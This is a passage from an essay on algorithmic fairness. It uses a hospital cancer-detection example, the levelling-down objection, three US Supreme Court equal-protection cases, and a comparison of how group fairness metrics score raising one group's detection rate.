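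A gap in detection rates is different, because the system misses some people's cancers. Still, it isn't obvious which individuals have a complaint about the gap. A patient in group A whose cancer the system misses fares as badly as a patient in B whose cancer it misses, and worse than the 60% of cancer patients in B whose cancers it finds. If patients in B have a complaint as individuals, it is probably about their chances. In *Why Health-Related Inequalities Matter and which Ones Do*, Voorhoeve, like Broome, thinks there is less unfairness if two patients who need the only available kidney have equal chances of getting it. Similarly, a patient in B could object that the system had a 60% chance of finding her cancer but an 80% chance of finding an equally serious one in A.

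However, a patient's chance of detection depends on how we describe her. Suppose the system finds every large tumour and misses every small one, and that 40% of the tumours in B are small but only 20% of those in A. This produces the rates at Start, but each patient's chance is either 100% or zero, depending on the size of her tumour, whichever group she is in. Thomsen calls this indirect differential treatment, because the system applies one rule to everyone but relies on a feature that is more common in one group.

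Someone who thinks that B as a group has a complaint might ask why the developers built a system that works best on the tumours group A tends to have. We would only notice this pattern by comparing groups, but the complaint could still belong to B's members. Voorhoeve defends social egalitarianism, the view that inequalities are bad when they undermine people's status as equal citizens. On this view, health inequalities are especially worrying when an already disadvantaged group, such as an ethnic minority, has worse health, because this can make its members second-class citizens. The group matters here because belonging to it affects people's standing, so we needn't suppose that the group has interests of its own.

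### What equal error rates are for

Someone could defend equal error rates by saying that whoever runs the system has a duty to treat the groups equally. This is a version of what Parfit called deontic egalitarianism, and it provides an answer to the levelling-down objection. On this view the fault lies in how the hospital treats people, so the defender needn't think that a natural disaster improves anything by making two groups equally badly off.

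But Cut A is something the hospital would do. If its duty is just to have equal error rates, Cut A fulfils it, so the hospital has some reason to adopt it. The defender could avoid this conclusion, as Parfit's deontic egalitarians can, by saying that B has a claim to be raised but no claim to have A brought down. If the hospital owes B only improvements it could make, it doesn't breach its duty by choosing Raise A only, unless it could have done something for B instead.

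Thomsen argues that none of the common requirements explains what is bad about algorithmic discrimination. In the tumour example, the hospital could equalise selection rates only by misdiagnosing people. In another example, the software is right about 99% of majority patients and 95% of minority patients, and nobody can make it more accurate for the minority. The hospital could equalise accuracy only by misdiagnosing more majority patients, which Thomsen thinks wouldn't be an improvement in any respect.

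Thomsen also considers a requirement that false alarms make up the same share of each group's errors. Suppose that untreated malignant tumours kill majority patients but not minority patients. The software is equally accurate for both groups, but it makes more false alarms for the majority and misses more cancers in the minority. If the hospital changed only the majority's diagnoses, it could meet this requirement by replacing some false alarms with missed cancers, which would kill majority patients without benefiting any minority patient.

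These are versions of Parfit's objection, so an egalitarian might answer that the changes are better in one respect but much worse overall. Thomsen replies that egalitarians care about how well people's whole lives go, and a rate of correct diagnosis may be weak evidence of that. The requirements also count a gap as equally bad whichever group is ahead. Closing it could take something from a group whose members already have worse lives, which egalitarians should oppose.

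This is a good reason not to treat a gap measure as a measure of equality in what matters. But Thomsen also concludes that, if we sometimes have no reason to equalise a rate, inequality in that rate can't be what makes other cases bad. That doesn't follow if, as Kagan and Kamm think, a property can matter in one context and not in another.

Thomsen proposes that indirect discrimination is bad when and because it causes harm. Any wrong diagnosis is bad for a patient, whereas a high-risk label is bad for a prisoner seeking parole whether or not it is correct. This could explain why people care most about accuracy in hospitals and most about the kind of error in parole decisions.

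Whether a system harms a group depends on what else its developers could have done. If they could have made it more accurate for the minority without making it less accurate for anyone else, they harmed minority patients by not doing so. If nobody could have made it more accurate for those patients, the errors are bad luck. If the hospital could choose Raise both but chooses Raise A only, it harms the five in every hundred patients in B whose cancers it would otherwise have found. If it has no options besides Start and Raise A only, choosing Raise A only harms nobody in B. The harm doesn't depend on how much A gains in either case.

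Hertweck and colleagues give group comparisons a more limited role. They think we should first decide how benefits ought to be distributed among individuals. Since no real system will achieve that distribution perfectly, we should check how far it falls short and whether the shortfalls affect some groups more than others. They call an unfair pattern of shortfalls a structural injustice, and they think fairness measures are supposed to detect it.

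Suppose a teacher marks a class of students who all deserve a B, but is biased against a small group and gives everyone in it a C. Because the group is so small, the marks are nearly equal across the class, and we might call them approximately just. We would find the bias only by comparing the groups. By contrast, the coin-tossing clerk's loans show no bias between groups but aren't distributed justly among individuals.

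In the hospital case, this approach separates two effects of "Raise A only". Suppose each group has 100 cancers and the system would ideally find them all.

| Decision | Missed in A | Missed in B | Total missed | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start (80, 60) | 20 | 40 | 60 | 20 |
| Raise A only (95, 60) | 5 | 40 | 45 | 35 |
| Raise both (95, 65) | 5 | 35 | 40 | 30 |
| Cut A (60, 60) | 40 | 40 | 80 | 0 |

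"Raise A only" brings the hospital closer to the ideal, but the remaining mistakes fall more heavily on B. Someone could therefore say that this option makes the system more just among individuals but less fair between groups.

Hertweck and colleagues say that balancing these aims is a moral question. One option they mention is to rule out every system that fails the group test and then choose whichever remaining one comes closest to the ideal. If the group test requires equality, only Cut A passes, so the hospital would have to choose it even though it misses the most cancers. They also consider requiring each group to reach a minimum level, as Mittelstadt and colleagues propose. With a minimum of 60%, all four decisions pass and the hospital would choose Raise both. Hertweck and colleagues think people can reasonably disagree about which test to use. Their account explains what a gap measure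 might be for, but doesn't settle whether a wider gap is unfair when nobody has lost anything.

### One decision at a time

Rawls's difference principle applies to a society's main institutions taken together, so developers who apply maximin to each system separately might produce a result that violates the principle. Suppose the hospital screens for both lung and bowel cancer, which are equally common, and has two options for each.

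| Choice | Lung cancer | Bowel cancer | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unequal systems | (95, 60) | (60, 95) | (77.5, 77.5) |
| Equal systems | (65, 65) | (65, 65) | (65, 65) |

Maximin favours the equal system both times, because its worst-off group is at 65 instead of 60. But both groups would have done better overall if the hospital had chosen the unequal system both times.

This happens because each group is behind for one of the cancers. If B were behind for both, the unequal systems would leave it at 60 overall and the equal ones at 65, so maximin would protect it. Developers usually worry about groups that do badly in many decisions at once. A low credit score, for example, could affect someone's chances of getting a job as well as a loan. A single system could also be extensive enough to count as a main institution, for example if it set everybody's taxes and benefits.

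So the example shows that we can't justify maximin for a single system just by saying that Rawls's principle requires it, though it doesn't show that maximin is a bad rule there. We also can't tell from one pair of detection rates whether Rawls would object to Raise A only. If group A is behind in most other ways, the change might help the worse-off group.

A similar question comes up for a single person's life. Voorhoeve compares Danielle, whose well-being is 20 in the first half of her life and 30 in the second, with Ebo, whose well-being is 25 throughout. There is a gap of five between them in each half, but each has a lifetime total of 50. Voorhoeve thinks the total is what matters for well-being. But he thinks being dominated or marginalised is bad whenever it happens, and that later advantages don't cancel it out. If B's low detection rate in one hospital marks its members as inferior,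 a higher rate somewhere else might not make up for it.

### When the other group does lose

People who deny that Raise A only is unfair rely on the premise that nobody in B is worse off. This can be false even if B's detection rate doesn't change. The worked example assumed that A's gain takes nothing away from B. But suppose the hospital's surgeons can operate on only 140 patients. At Start, the system finds 140 cancers, and they can operate on all of these patients. Under Raise A only, it finds 155. If the surgeons choose at random among these patients, they will operate on about 54 of the 60 from B. B's detection rate is still 60%, but about six of its patients have lost their operations.

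Economists and philosophers call a good positional if it is worth less to one person when other people have more of it. Thomsen's example is a university that uses software to rank applicants and admits the top 100. Suppose 60 of the places go to group A and 40 to group B. New software then recognises ability in group A more reliably, so many of A's applicants score higher, while nobody in B scores lower. This looks like raising up if we measure the groups by their scores, but if ten more applicants from A get in, ten fewer from B do, and the split becomes 70 to 30.

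Jobs work the same way when the number of vacancies is fixed. Online advertising can too, since advertisers compete for the same space. In such cases, whether a change counts as raising up depends on whether we measure scores or places. A change may look like a gain that harms nobody if we measure scores, even though it transfers places from B to A.

A fixed number of places also creates a difficulty for Thomsen's account, because retraining the software can change which applicants the university rejects but not how many. The software might then seem to cause no additional harm even if most of the people it rejects belong to a minority. Thomsen replies that the same rejection can do more harm to somebody who is already vulnerable, perhaps because they are poor or have fewer other opportunities, so moving rejections from the majority to the minority can increase the total harm.

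A gap can also harm people by affecting how others see them, or how they see themselves. Thomsen imagines a hospital that uses software to diagnose majority patients and tosses a coin for minority patients. Minority patients get worse diagnoses, and those who learn about the practice will reasonably feel neglected and humiliated. Other people may wrongly take it as evidence that the groups differ in some important way. This can lead to stereotyping, loss of trust and discrimination elsewhere, which can harm members of the group who have never been to the hospital.

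These effects could lower the detection rate too. Suppose that, after Raise A only, one in ten people in B stops coming for screening because they no longer trust the hospital. If the system still finds 60% of the cancers among those who come, it will find only 54% of all cancers in B. The outcome is then (95, 54), and B is worse off on the original scale.

Voorhoeve describes another way one group's gain can leave another worse off. When better-off people become healthier or wealthier, their society may come to expect a standard of appearance or ability that others can't meet. Somebody whose own condition hasn't changed may then feel ashamed of it. Large inequalities can also lead the best-off to feel superior and to think they owe less fortunate people no explanation for the institutions they share.

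These effects depend on the circumstances. Social egalitarians don't object to every gap, since people can often live together as equals despite a gap. But Voorhoeve says they always object to a health inequality that exists because somebody failed to give people's interests equal consideration. Raise A only might be an example, depending on how it came about. If researchers looked for a better test for both groups and found one that works only for A, the hospital may not have neglected anybody. But if nobody thought B's cancers worth studying, the larger gap is a sign that the hospital or the researchers care less about B.

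Patients in B would still have this second complaint if the hospital gave up the new test, because the researchers would still have neglected them. Mittelstadt and colleagues argue that levelling down can itself show a lack of equal concern, contribute to stigma and weaken solidarity between groups. If patients in A lost a useful test and blamed group B for it, members of B could have worse relations with their neighbours and no better treatment.

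Someone who accepts the Pareto condition can agree with all of this. If Raise A takes away B's operations, drives away its patients or makes people think less of them, it leaves B worse off and the condition doesn't apply. To find out whether the two sides disagree, we have to remove these effects. Temkin thinks it would be unfair that the child who must die missed the berries that made Katie immortal, even if the child had never heard of Katie. Someone who thinks unfairness always involves a loss, in status or anything else, has to deny this.

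### Three cases in the US Supreme Court

US courts have had to decide whether the government treats people unequally when it takes a benefit away from everyone, and whether someone can challenge a benefit that others get when removing it wouldn't help the challenger.

The U.S. Supreme Court considered the first of these questions in *Palmer v. Thompson* (1971). Jackson, Mississippi, had run five public swimming pools, four for white people and one for Black people. After a federal court ruled this segregation unconstitutional, the city opened its parks, golf courses and zoo to everyone. But it closed the four pools it owned and gave up its lease on the fifth, which the YMCA went on running for white people only. Black residents sued to make the city reopen the pools to everyone.

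The plaintiffs lost by five votes to four. Justice Black, writing for the majority, said that the city had no constitutional duty to run swimming pools, and that it had closed them to Black and white people alike. There was evidence that the city had acted out of opposition to integration, but also that officials thought integrated pools would be unsafe and lose money. Justice Black thought that courts couldn't strike down a law solely because of lawmakers' motives. Eisenberg (1986), in *Palmer v. Thompson*, notes that two decisions, in 1976 and 1977, undermined this view.

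Justice White, dissenting, denied that the closures affected both groups equally. He wrote that white residents would be disappointed, and perhaps angry, at losing the pools. Black residents would be too, but the city had also officially told them that they weren't fit to swim with white people. He added that the closures could deter Black residents from challenging segregation elsewhere, since they now knew that "the price of protest is high". Justice Blackmun, concurring, said he couldn't find any such official message of inferiority in the closures.

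If we count only public pools, closing them is levelling down, because everyone ends up with none. White argues that this count leaves out what the city did to Black residents' standing. His complaint is stronger than the one against Cut A, because the city harmed the people whom equal treatment was meant to protect. It also implies that the groups can be equal on one scale and unequal on another. To decide between the majority and White, we have to judge what the closures meant, which we can't learn from the number of pools.

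The U.S. Supreme Court case *Heckler v. Mathews* (1984) is closer to the hospital's choice. Until 1977, a man could claim Social Security benefits based on his wife's work only if he depended on her for half of his support, while a woman claiming on her husband's work didn't have to prove this. After the Court struck down part of this rule, Congress dropped the test. To save money, it also reduced these benefits by the amount of any government pension the person received. For five years, it exempted people who would have qualified under the old rules, so women were exempt automatically but men only if they depended on their wives. Congress added that if a court found the exemption invalid, nobody would get it.

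Robert Mathews, a retired postal worker, was entitled to $153.30 a month, but his pension of $573 reduced this to nothing. A woman in his position would have been exempt from the reduction and received the full amount. If the courts had struck down the exemption, Mathews would still have received nothing, because Congress had arranged for women to lose it in that case. The exemption therefore has the same structure as Raise A only, since it gave some people more than they would have had without it and left Mathews with the same amount.

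The lower court thought Congress had included this provision to discourage people from suing. The U.S. Supreme Court held unanimously that Mathews had suffered an injury that a court could put right. Justice Brennan explained that Mathews was asserting a right to equal treatment, not a right to a particular amount of money. A court can remedy unequal treatment either by extending a benefit to the people left out or by taking it away from everyone. Mathews still lost, because the justices thought the exemption was a justified way to protect people who had planned their retirement under the old rules.

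Mathews could complain about a benefit to others even though removing it wouldn't have brought him any money, which at first seems to support the comparative view. But the Court also said that discrimination can injure people by stigmatising them as inferior and as less worthy members of the political community, and someone who accepts the Pareto condition can count that as a way of being worse off. Broome could accept the ruling even without the stigma, because he thinks unfairness is bad for a person whatever they feel about it.

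In *Sessions v. Morales-Santana* (2017), the U.S. Supreme Court required the government to end an advantage that unmarried mothers had over unmarried fathers. A child born abroad to one American parent could be a citizen only if that parent had lived in the United States for long enough, and the law set a much shorter period for unmarried mothers. Luis Morales-Santana was born in the Dominican Republic to an American father who had fallen twenty days short of the longer requirement. He argued that he should be a citizen because he would have been one if his American parent had been his mother, with the same length of residence.

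Six of the eight justices who decided the case held that the difference violated the right to equal protection. Justice Ginsburg's opinion for them based the remedy on what Congress would have wanted. Courts usually extend a benefit to the people left out, which here would have meant applying the shorter period to fathers. But Courthouse News quotes her conclusion that Congress would have preferred to keep the general rule and remove the mothers' exception. Until Congress acted, the longer requirement, by then five years, would apply to unmarried mothers too, but not retroactively. Morales-Santana won his argument about equality but didn't become a citizen. The Volokh Conspiracy, a legal blog, notes that lawyers have called this kind of remedy "leveling down" and "the mean remedy".

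The mothers' exception had also been a kind of raising up, because it helped their children without changing the rule for fathers, but the Court still treated it as unlawful discrimination. The Court didn't hold that the longer requirement was fairer than the shorter one. Either would have satisfied equal protection if it applied to both sexes, just as (60, 60) and (95, 95) both have a gap of zero, so Ginsburg had to choose between them on other grounds.

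These decisions don't settle whether unequal detection rates are unfair. The objections in *Mathews* and *Morales-Santana* were to rules that explicitly treated men and women differently, and the Court compared the rules, not the average outcomes for each sex. A hospital that deliberately used a worse test for group B would invite the same objection. If it used one test for everyone and the test happened to work better for A, patients in B would need a different argument. In *Palmer*, treating everyone alike was enough for the majority, although White warned that a rule can be identical for both groups and still burden one more.

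## How fairness measures score the four decisions

A judge can weigh motives and meanings case by case, but software that checks or improves fairness needs a formula. The formula determines whether Raise A only counts as making the system less fair. Most formulas use only the two detection rates, *a* for group A and *b* for group B.

### Differences and ratios

The gap in the earlier tables is the difference between the two rates. The other common gap measure divides one rate by the other. Yeh, Metevier and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing the Relationship Between Difference and Ratio-Based Fairness Metrics*, write both so that 0 is the best score:

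difference = |a − b|

ratio score = 1 − (lower rate ÷ higher rate)

B's rate is 0.75 of A's at Start, 0.63 under Raise A only, 0.68 under Raise both and equal to A's under Cut A. The ratio score is the difference divided by the higher rate, and it puts the four decisions in the same order as the difference. Both measures score Raise A only and Raise both as less fair than Start.

The difference and the ratio can still give opposite results for a change that helps both groups. Suppose a new test would raise A's rate from 80 to 95 and B's from 60 to 72. The difference grows from 20 to 23, so the change is less fair by that measure. B's rate goes from 75% of A's to almost 76%, so the change is fairer by the ratio. With A at 95, the two measures give opposite results whenever B ends up between 71.25 and 75.

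The choice between the difference and the ratio matters most when the rates are low. Yeh and colleagues imagine a program that wrongly labels 2% of Black defendants and 1% of white defendants as likely to reoffend. The difference is only one percentage point, but Black defendants are twice as likely to get the wrong label. A small ratio score guarantees a small difference, but not the other way round, which is one reason Yeh and colleagues prefer the ratio unless there is a reason to use the difference in a particular application. They also asked five sets of authors why they had used the difference, and all five said they had followed earlier papers.

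A ratio's weakness is that it depends on whether we count cancers found or cancers missed. Suppose the system goes from (80, 60) to (90, 75). B's detection rate rises from 75% of A's to 83%, so by this ratio the system has become fairer. But the share of cancers missed falls from 20% to 10% for A and from 40% to 25% for B. A's miss rate therefore drops from half of B's to two fifths, and by this ratio the system has become less fair. The difference between the groups is the same size whichever way we count.

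Detection rates also cannot exceed 100%, so a rate of 80% cannot double. Some health researchers therefore use indices designed for bounded scales. According to *When the technical is also normative*, 21 of 44 studies of health inequality used at least one of two such indices.

With more than two groups, there are many ways to combine the differences. *A Unified Framework for Analyzing and Optimizing a Class of Convex Fairness* (Tsang and Shehadeh, 2022) lists eight, including the range (the highest level minus the lowest), the standard deviation and the sum of all pairwise differences. For two groups, each of the eight is a fixed multiple of the difference, so they all rank the four decisions the same way. For three groups at 60, 60 and 80, raising the second group to 70 lowers the standard deviation but leaves the range and the sum of pairwise differences unchanged.

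### How one formula gives two answers

The economist Anthony Atkinson devised a family of inequality indices for incomes. One member of the family, applied to two groups, is

Atkinson index = 1 − √(a × b) ÷ ((a + b)/2)

The square root of *a* × *b* is the geometric mean of the two rates. It equals the ordinary average when the rates are equal and falls further below it as they move apart. At Start the geometric mean is 69.3 and the average is 70, so the index is 0.010. Under Raise A only they are 75.5 and 77.5, and the index is 0.026. The index is 0.018 under Raise both and 0 under Cut A, so it ranks the decisions in the same order as the gap does.

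Health economists also use such indices to measure welfare. Love-Koh, Griffin and colleagues (2020), in *Methods to promote equity in health resource allocation*, give the general form:

welfare = average × (1 − inequality)

With Atkinson's index, welfare is the geometric mean, which is 69.3 at Start, 75.5 under Raise A only, 78.6 under Raise both and 60 under Cut A. Raise A only increases welfare because it raises the average by nearly 11% and lowers the factor for inequality by less than 2%. For any values with *b* above zero, raising *a* increases *a* × *b* and therefore the geometric mean.

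The index penalises raising up and the welfare value rewards it, although both are calculated from the same two averages. Raise A only therefore counts as a step back if the hospital measures fairness by the index, and as an improvement if it uses the welfare value.

Two papers from 2018 divide in the same way, and they share two authors, Hoda Heidari and Krishna Gummadi. Speicher, Heidari and colleagues (2018), in *A Unified Approach to Quantifying Algorithmic Unfairness*, wanted to say which of two unfair algorithms is more unfair. They used generalised entropy, another family of income inequality indices. If each person *i* gets a benefit xᵢ, the average benefit is μ, and α is a number other than 0 or 1, the index is

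E = [average of (xᵢ/μ)^α − 1] ÷ [α(α − 1)]

Heidari and colleagues proposed a welfare measure instead:

W = average of xᵢ^α, with α between 0 and 1

In this approach, a developer imagines being one of the people the system makes decisions about, without knowing which one. The fairest system is then the one a cautious person would choose from this position, and a lower α makes the person more cautious.

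We put the groups' detection rates into both formulas with α at 0.5. From "Start" to "Raise A only", W rises from 0.835 to 0.875, which counts as fairer, and E rises from 0.010 to 0.026, which counts as less fair. The formulas disagree because E divides every benefit by the average, so it depends only on how the benefit is shared, not on how much there is.

### The axioms behind them

Both papers justify their formulas by axioms, which are general requirements that a good measure should meet. They share two axioms. A measure should depend only on the amounts of benefit, not on who receives them. The score should also improve when some benefit moves from a better-off person to a worse-off one without reversing their positions. Economists call this second axiom the Pigou-Dalton transfer principle.

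The measures differ in how they respond when the total benefit changes. Speicher and colleagues require a perfect score of zero whenever everyone gets the same benefit, and their index also stays the same if everyone's benefit is multiplied by the same number. Heidari and colleagues require monotonicity, meaning the score must go up if everyone is better off. No measure can meet both the zero requirement and monotonicity, because systems at (60, 60) and (95, 95) must tie under the first, while the system at (95, 95) must score higher under monotonicity.

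Heidari and colleagues first require their measure to satisfy monotonicity, indifference to who gets what, and the separability that prioritarians also accept. Any continuous measure that meets all three is a sum of the same function applied to each person's benefit, xᵢ. They then require that multiplying everyone's benefit by the same number leave the ranking unchanged. The function must therefore be xᵢ^α when α is above zero, −xᵢ^α when α is below zero, or the logarithm of xᵢ when α is zero. The logarithm ranks decisions in the same order as the geometric mean. As α approaches negative infinity, the ranking approaches leximin.

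Maximin is a poor way to compare systems because it has no tie-break. *Pessimistic Evaluation* (Diaz, 2024), which studies search engines and recommender systems, requires a measure to reward any gain to one user that leaves the others as they were. This is stricter than the Pareto condition, which only forbids a penalty. Maximin fails the requirement because it often gives ties. In one search competition, 83% of the entries tied when Diaz compared them by their worst result. Leximin meets the requirement. The geometric mean almost does, but if the system found none of B's cancers, it would be zero whatever happened to A. Evaluators of search engines therefore replace a zero with a very small number.

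### Inequality between groups and between patients

Speicher and colleagues designed their index for individuals as well as groups. To compare detection rates, they give each person who has the condition a benefit of 1 if the system finds it and 0 if the system misses it. The index is the sum of two parts. The between-group part is the inequality that would remain if everyone received their group's average benefit. The within-group part is a weighted sum of the inequality inside each group. With α at 2, the value Speicher and colleagues use in their experiments, the four decisions score as follows, and lower is fairer.

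| Decision | Between groups | Within groups | Whole index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start (80, 60) | 0.010 | 0.204 | 0.214 |
| Raise A only (95, 60) | 0.025 | 0.120 | 0.145 |
| Raise both (95, 65) | 0.018 | 0.107 | 0.125 |
| Cut A (60, 60) | 0 | 0.333 | 0.333 |

Under Raise A only, inequality between groups more than doubles, but the whole index falls by a third because fewer patients in A have a missed cancer while others have theirs found. Cut A removes all the inequality between groups but has the worst overall score. An egalitarian who cares about equality between patients rather than between groups could therefore judge Raise A only to be fairer than Start.

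Speicher and colleagues prove a more general result about this conflict. Suppose that, among systems that meet the same standard of accuracy, the one with the least overall inequality doesn't also have the least inequality between groups. Then minimising only between-group inequality raises within-group inequality by more than it lowers between-group inequality.

However, the fall in the whole index depends on the yes-or-no scale. When a benefit can only be 0 or 1, the whole index equals ½(1/μ − 1), where μ is the overall detection rate, so it ranks systems by how many cancers they find. Heidari and colleagues' measure does the same for any α. On a scale with more steps, such as years of life gained, a benefit to the best-off can make the whole index worse. If two patients each gain one year and one of them then gains another, the index rises from 0 to 0.056.

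The between-group part also depends on the groups' sizes, unlike the difference between their rates. Suppose 70% of the healthy people a program assesses belong to one group. If the program wrongly flags 80% of that group and 60% of the other, the between-group part is 0.06. If the rates are swapped, it is 0.04. The difference is 20 percentage points in both cases.

### Measures that count both the gap and the level

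Several researchers have tried to build a measure that penalises wide gaps without rewarding levelling down. In *A note on Brock*, Norheim (2009) responds to the philosopher Dan Brock, who questioned equal health as a goal because of the levelling-down objection. Norheim accepts that levelling down is never good all things considered, but thinks equality often is, and suggests combining equality with average health in the health achievement index.

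This index is a weighted average of people's health in which poorer people count for more. *Using extended concentration and achievement indices to study socioeconomic inequality*, a study of child malnutrition in Nigeria, sets out the definition. The weights depend on each group's place in the order from poorest to richest, which *Using Inequality Measures to Incorporate Environmental Justice into Regulatory Analyses* takes at the midpoint of the group. If A is the richer half of the hospital's patients and B the poorer half, the standard weights are a quarter for A and three quarters for B:

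achievement = 0.25a + 0.75b

The scores are 65 for Start, 68.75 for Raise A only, 72.5 for Raise both and 60 for Cut A. These are exactly half the overall scores that a pluralist egalitarian gives if the gap has a weight of 0.5. So the index ranks the decisions by how good they are overall, and someone who thinks Raise A only is less fair than Start but better overall could accept it. They would judge fairness by the inequality part alone, which rises from 0.071 for Start to 0.113 for Raise A only.

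Unlike the geometric mean, the achievement index uses information from outside the hospital. If A is the poorer group, the weights swap, and "Raise A only" increases the score from 75 to 86.25. This takes account of Temkin's point that a higher detection rate for a group that is behind in other ways might reduce inequality.

Norheim and Asada (2009), in *The ideal of equal health revisited*, add a principle about which inequalities are unfair. Every person or group should have equal health unless equality would require making somebody less healthy or nobody yet has the technology to improve health further. They point out that people who died of AIDS in the early 1980s suffered terribly but not unfairly, since no treatment existed, whereas the same deaths now would be unfair. On this principle, if Raise both is possible, it is unfair to leave B at 60 instead of raising it to 65. If nobody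 knows how to improve the test for B, the gap isn't unfair, however large it is.

*Fair Without Leveling Down* makes the gap and the level into separate penalties. Maheshwari, Bellet and colleagues (2023), in *Fair Without Leveling Down*, consider groups that several traits define at once, such as young Black women. They compare a model whose worst and best groups have detection rates of 50% and 60% with another whose worst and best groups have 65% and 95%. A ratio measure favours the first model, although the second does better at both ends. Their alternative, α-intersectional fairness, uses α as a weight between 0 and 1:

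score = α × (worst group's miss rate) + (1 − α) × (1 − lowest miss rate ÷ highest miss rate)

The published formula omits "1 −" from the second part. Without it, the measure would penalise equality and would not give the threshold that Maheshwari and colleagues report for their example.

With α at 0.5, the recommended default, the scores are 0.45 for Start, 0.64 for Raise A only, 0.60 for Raise both and 0.20 for Cut A. Lower is fairer, so Cut A still comes first. The first part of the formula depends only on the worst group, and the system misses 40% of B's cancers at both Start and Cut A. Only the second part differs between them, so Cut A beats Start for every α below 1. Raise both beats Start only if α is above about 0.88.

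The same problem arises in the example that motivated the measure. Maheshwari and colleagues find that the model with 65% and 95% counts as fairer only when α is above 0.81. They recommend 0.75 when mistakes harm some groups more than others or when data about disadvantaged groups are unreliable, and 0.25 when no group is much worse off or the law requires similar outcomes. At both settings, and at the default, the measure favours the model with worse results for both the worst-off and best-off groups. The first part of the measure does get worse when levelling down also hurts the worst-off group, but the ratio can still outweigh this.

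### Comparing each group with its own potential

A gap of 20 points might reflect neglect, or it might reflect a cancer that is harder to see in one group. *Maximin Relative Improvement* tries to allow for this. For each group, it takes the improvement that a system achieves over a simple baseline and divides it by the largest improvement possible for that group:

relative improvement = (baseline risk − actual risk) ÷ (baseline risk − lowest achievable risk)

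A system's score is the lower of the two groups' results. The example doesn't include the numbers needed to score the four decisions, so suppose the baseline finds 50% of cancers in each group and the best possible system for group A finds 95%. The scores then depend on the best possible detection rate for group B.

| Decision | If B's best is 65 | If B's best is 95 |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.67 | 0.22 |
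| Raise A only | 0.67 | 0.22 |
| Raise both | 1 | 0.33 |
| Cut A | 0.22 | 0.22 |

If B's best is 65, both groups get two thirds of the improvement possible for them at Start, so Start scores as equal. Cut A scores much worse, because A gets only ten of a possible 45 points. If B's best is 95, Start scores low because B gets so little of what it could, and Cut A scores no worse. The fairness score does not fall under Raise A only in either case, although a gap measure would score Cut A as fairer than Raise A only.

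The paper's real example is predicting the incomes of workers in North Dakota from their age. Age is about ten times more useful for predicting non-white workers' incomes than white workers'. One established method minimises the largest absolute shortfall from any group's best result. It gives non-white workers 82% of their possible improvement but leaves white workers worse off than under the baseline, at −74%. Maximising the smaller of the two groups' percentages gives both 57%. Groups often differ in how much they can improve, and only 27% of 400 comparisons across US states involved two groups with roughly similar potential.

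The best achievable result is a questionable standard if researchers have neglected a group. B's best might be 65 only because nobody collected good data about B's cancers, and then the measure would not penalise the neglect. Norheim and Asada discuss a related idea that the economists Sudhir Anand and Amartya Sen call shortfall equality. Women tend to live a few years longer than men, so if both have a life expectancy of 60, women fall further short of what they could reach. Norheim and Asada would excuse a difference that comes from the limits of technology, but not one that comes from biology.

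*Maximin Relative Improvement* also lacks strong monotonicity, which requires that no group lose when more systems become available. Suppose the baseline is (50, 50) and the best available system for both groups is (60, 60). Then a new test gives (70, 50), and the hospital can mix the two by choosing at random for each patient. A's best is now 70, so at (60, 60) A has only half its potential improvement while B has all of it. The measure favours a mixture at about (63, 57), which gives both groups two thirds of their potential improvement but leaves B worse off than before the test was invented. The paper notes that no criterion has every desirable property, and advises people to decide which properties matter in their setting before choosing a measure.

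### Why a measure has to take a side

The table shows the scores, under the assumptions that B's best is 65 (for relative improvement) and that A is richer (for the achievement index).

| Measure | Fairer score | Start | Raise A only | Raise both | Cut A | Pareto condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference | lower | 20 | 35 | 30 | 0 | breaks |
| Ratio B/A | higher | 0.75 | 0.63 | 0.68 | 1 | breaks |
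| Atkinson index | lower | 0.010 | 0.026 | 0.018 | 0 | breaks |
| Generalised entropy, between groups (α = 2) | lower | 0.010 | 0.025 | 0.018 | 0 | breaks |
| α-intersectional fairness (α = 0.5) | lower | 0.45 | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.20 | breaks |
| Generalised entropy, all patients (α = 2) | lower | 0.214 | 0.145 | 0.125 | 0.333 | obeys on a yes-or-no scale |
| Minimum | higher | 60 | 60 | 65 | 60 | obeys, with ties |
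| Relative improvement | higher | 0.67 | 0.67 | 1 | 0.22 | obeys, with ties |
| Geometric mean | higher | 69.3 | 75.5 | 78.6 | 60 | obeys |
| Heidari and colleagues' welfare (α = 0.5) | higher | 0.835 | 0.875 | 0.890 | 0.775 | obeys |
| Health achievement index | higher | 65 | 68.75 | 72.5 | 60 | obeys |

No measure can meet both the Pareto condition and one of Tsang and Shehadeh's basic axioms, which is that a measure of unfairness should be zero when all groups have the same outcome, and only then. Under that axiom, Cut A must score zero and Start must score more than zero. But going from Cut A to Start helps A and harms nobody, so a measure that scores Start as less fair breaks the Pareto condition.

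It wouldn't help to weaken the axiom to say only that every equal outcome is perfectly fair, leaving open whether some unequal outcomes are too. A measure that met both this axiom and the Pareto condition would give every decision the same score. For example, nobody does worse under (95, 60) than under the equal decision at its lower rate, (60, 60), which is perfectly fair. By the Pareto condition, (95, 60) can't be less fair than (60, 60), so it must be perfectly fair too. The same argument works for every other pair of rates.

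Someone who wants to keep the Pareto condition must therefore deny that equality is always perfectly fair and say that (60, 60) can be less fair than (95, 95). Hooker's case of the burned money supports this, since he thinks treating people equally badly is unfair to each of them. Someone who wants every equal outcome to be perfectly fair, as Broome's theory implies for equal claims, must give up the Pareto condition. By picking a formula, a developer also decides whether the score falls, rises or stays the same when *a* rises and *b* does not change.

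### The fairness-accuracy frontier

Liang and colleagues compare systems on A's error rate, B's error rate and the gap between them, instead of using a single score. One system beats another if it is no higher on any of the three and lower on at least one. The fairness-accuracy frontier consists of every available system that no other system beats.

If we compare only these four decisions, Raise A only is ruled out, because Raise both misses as few of A's cancers, fewer of B's, and has a smaller gap. Start and Cut A remain because each has a smaller gap than Raise both, although each is worse for both groups. If we considered only the two error rates, Raise both would beat the other three.

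Liang and colleagues also let the designer choose between systems at random for each patient. If the hospital used Raise both for two thirds of its patients and Cut A for the rest, it would find 83.3% of A's cancers and 63.3% of B's. The gap would be 20 points, the same as at Start, but both groups would do better, so Start is not on the frontier either. The frontier is a straight line from Raise both to Cut A. Moving along it towards Cut A narrows the gap but makes both groups worse off.

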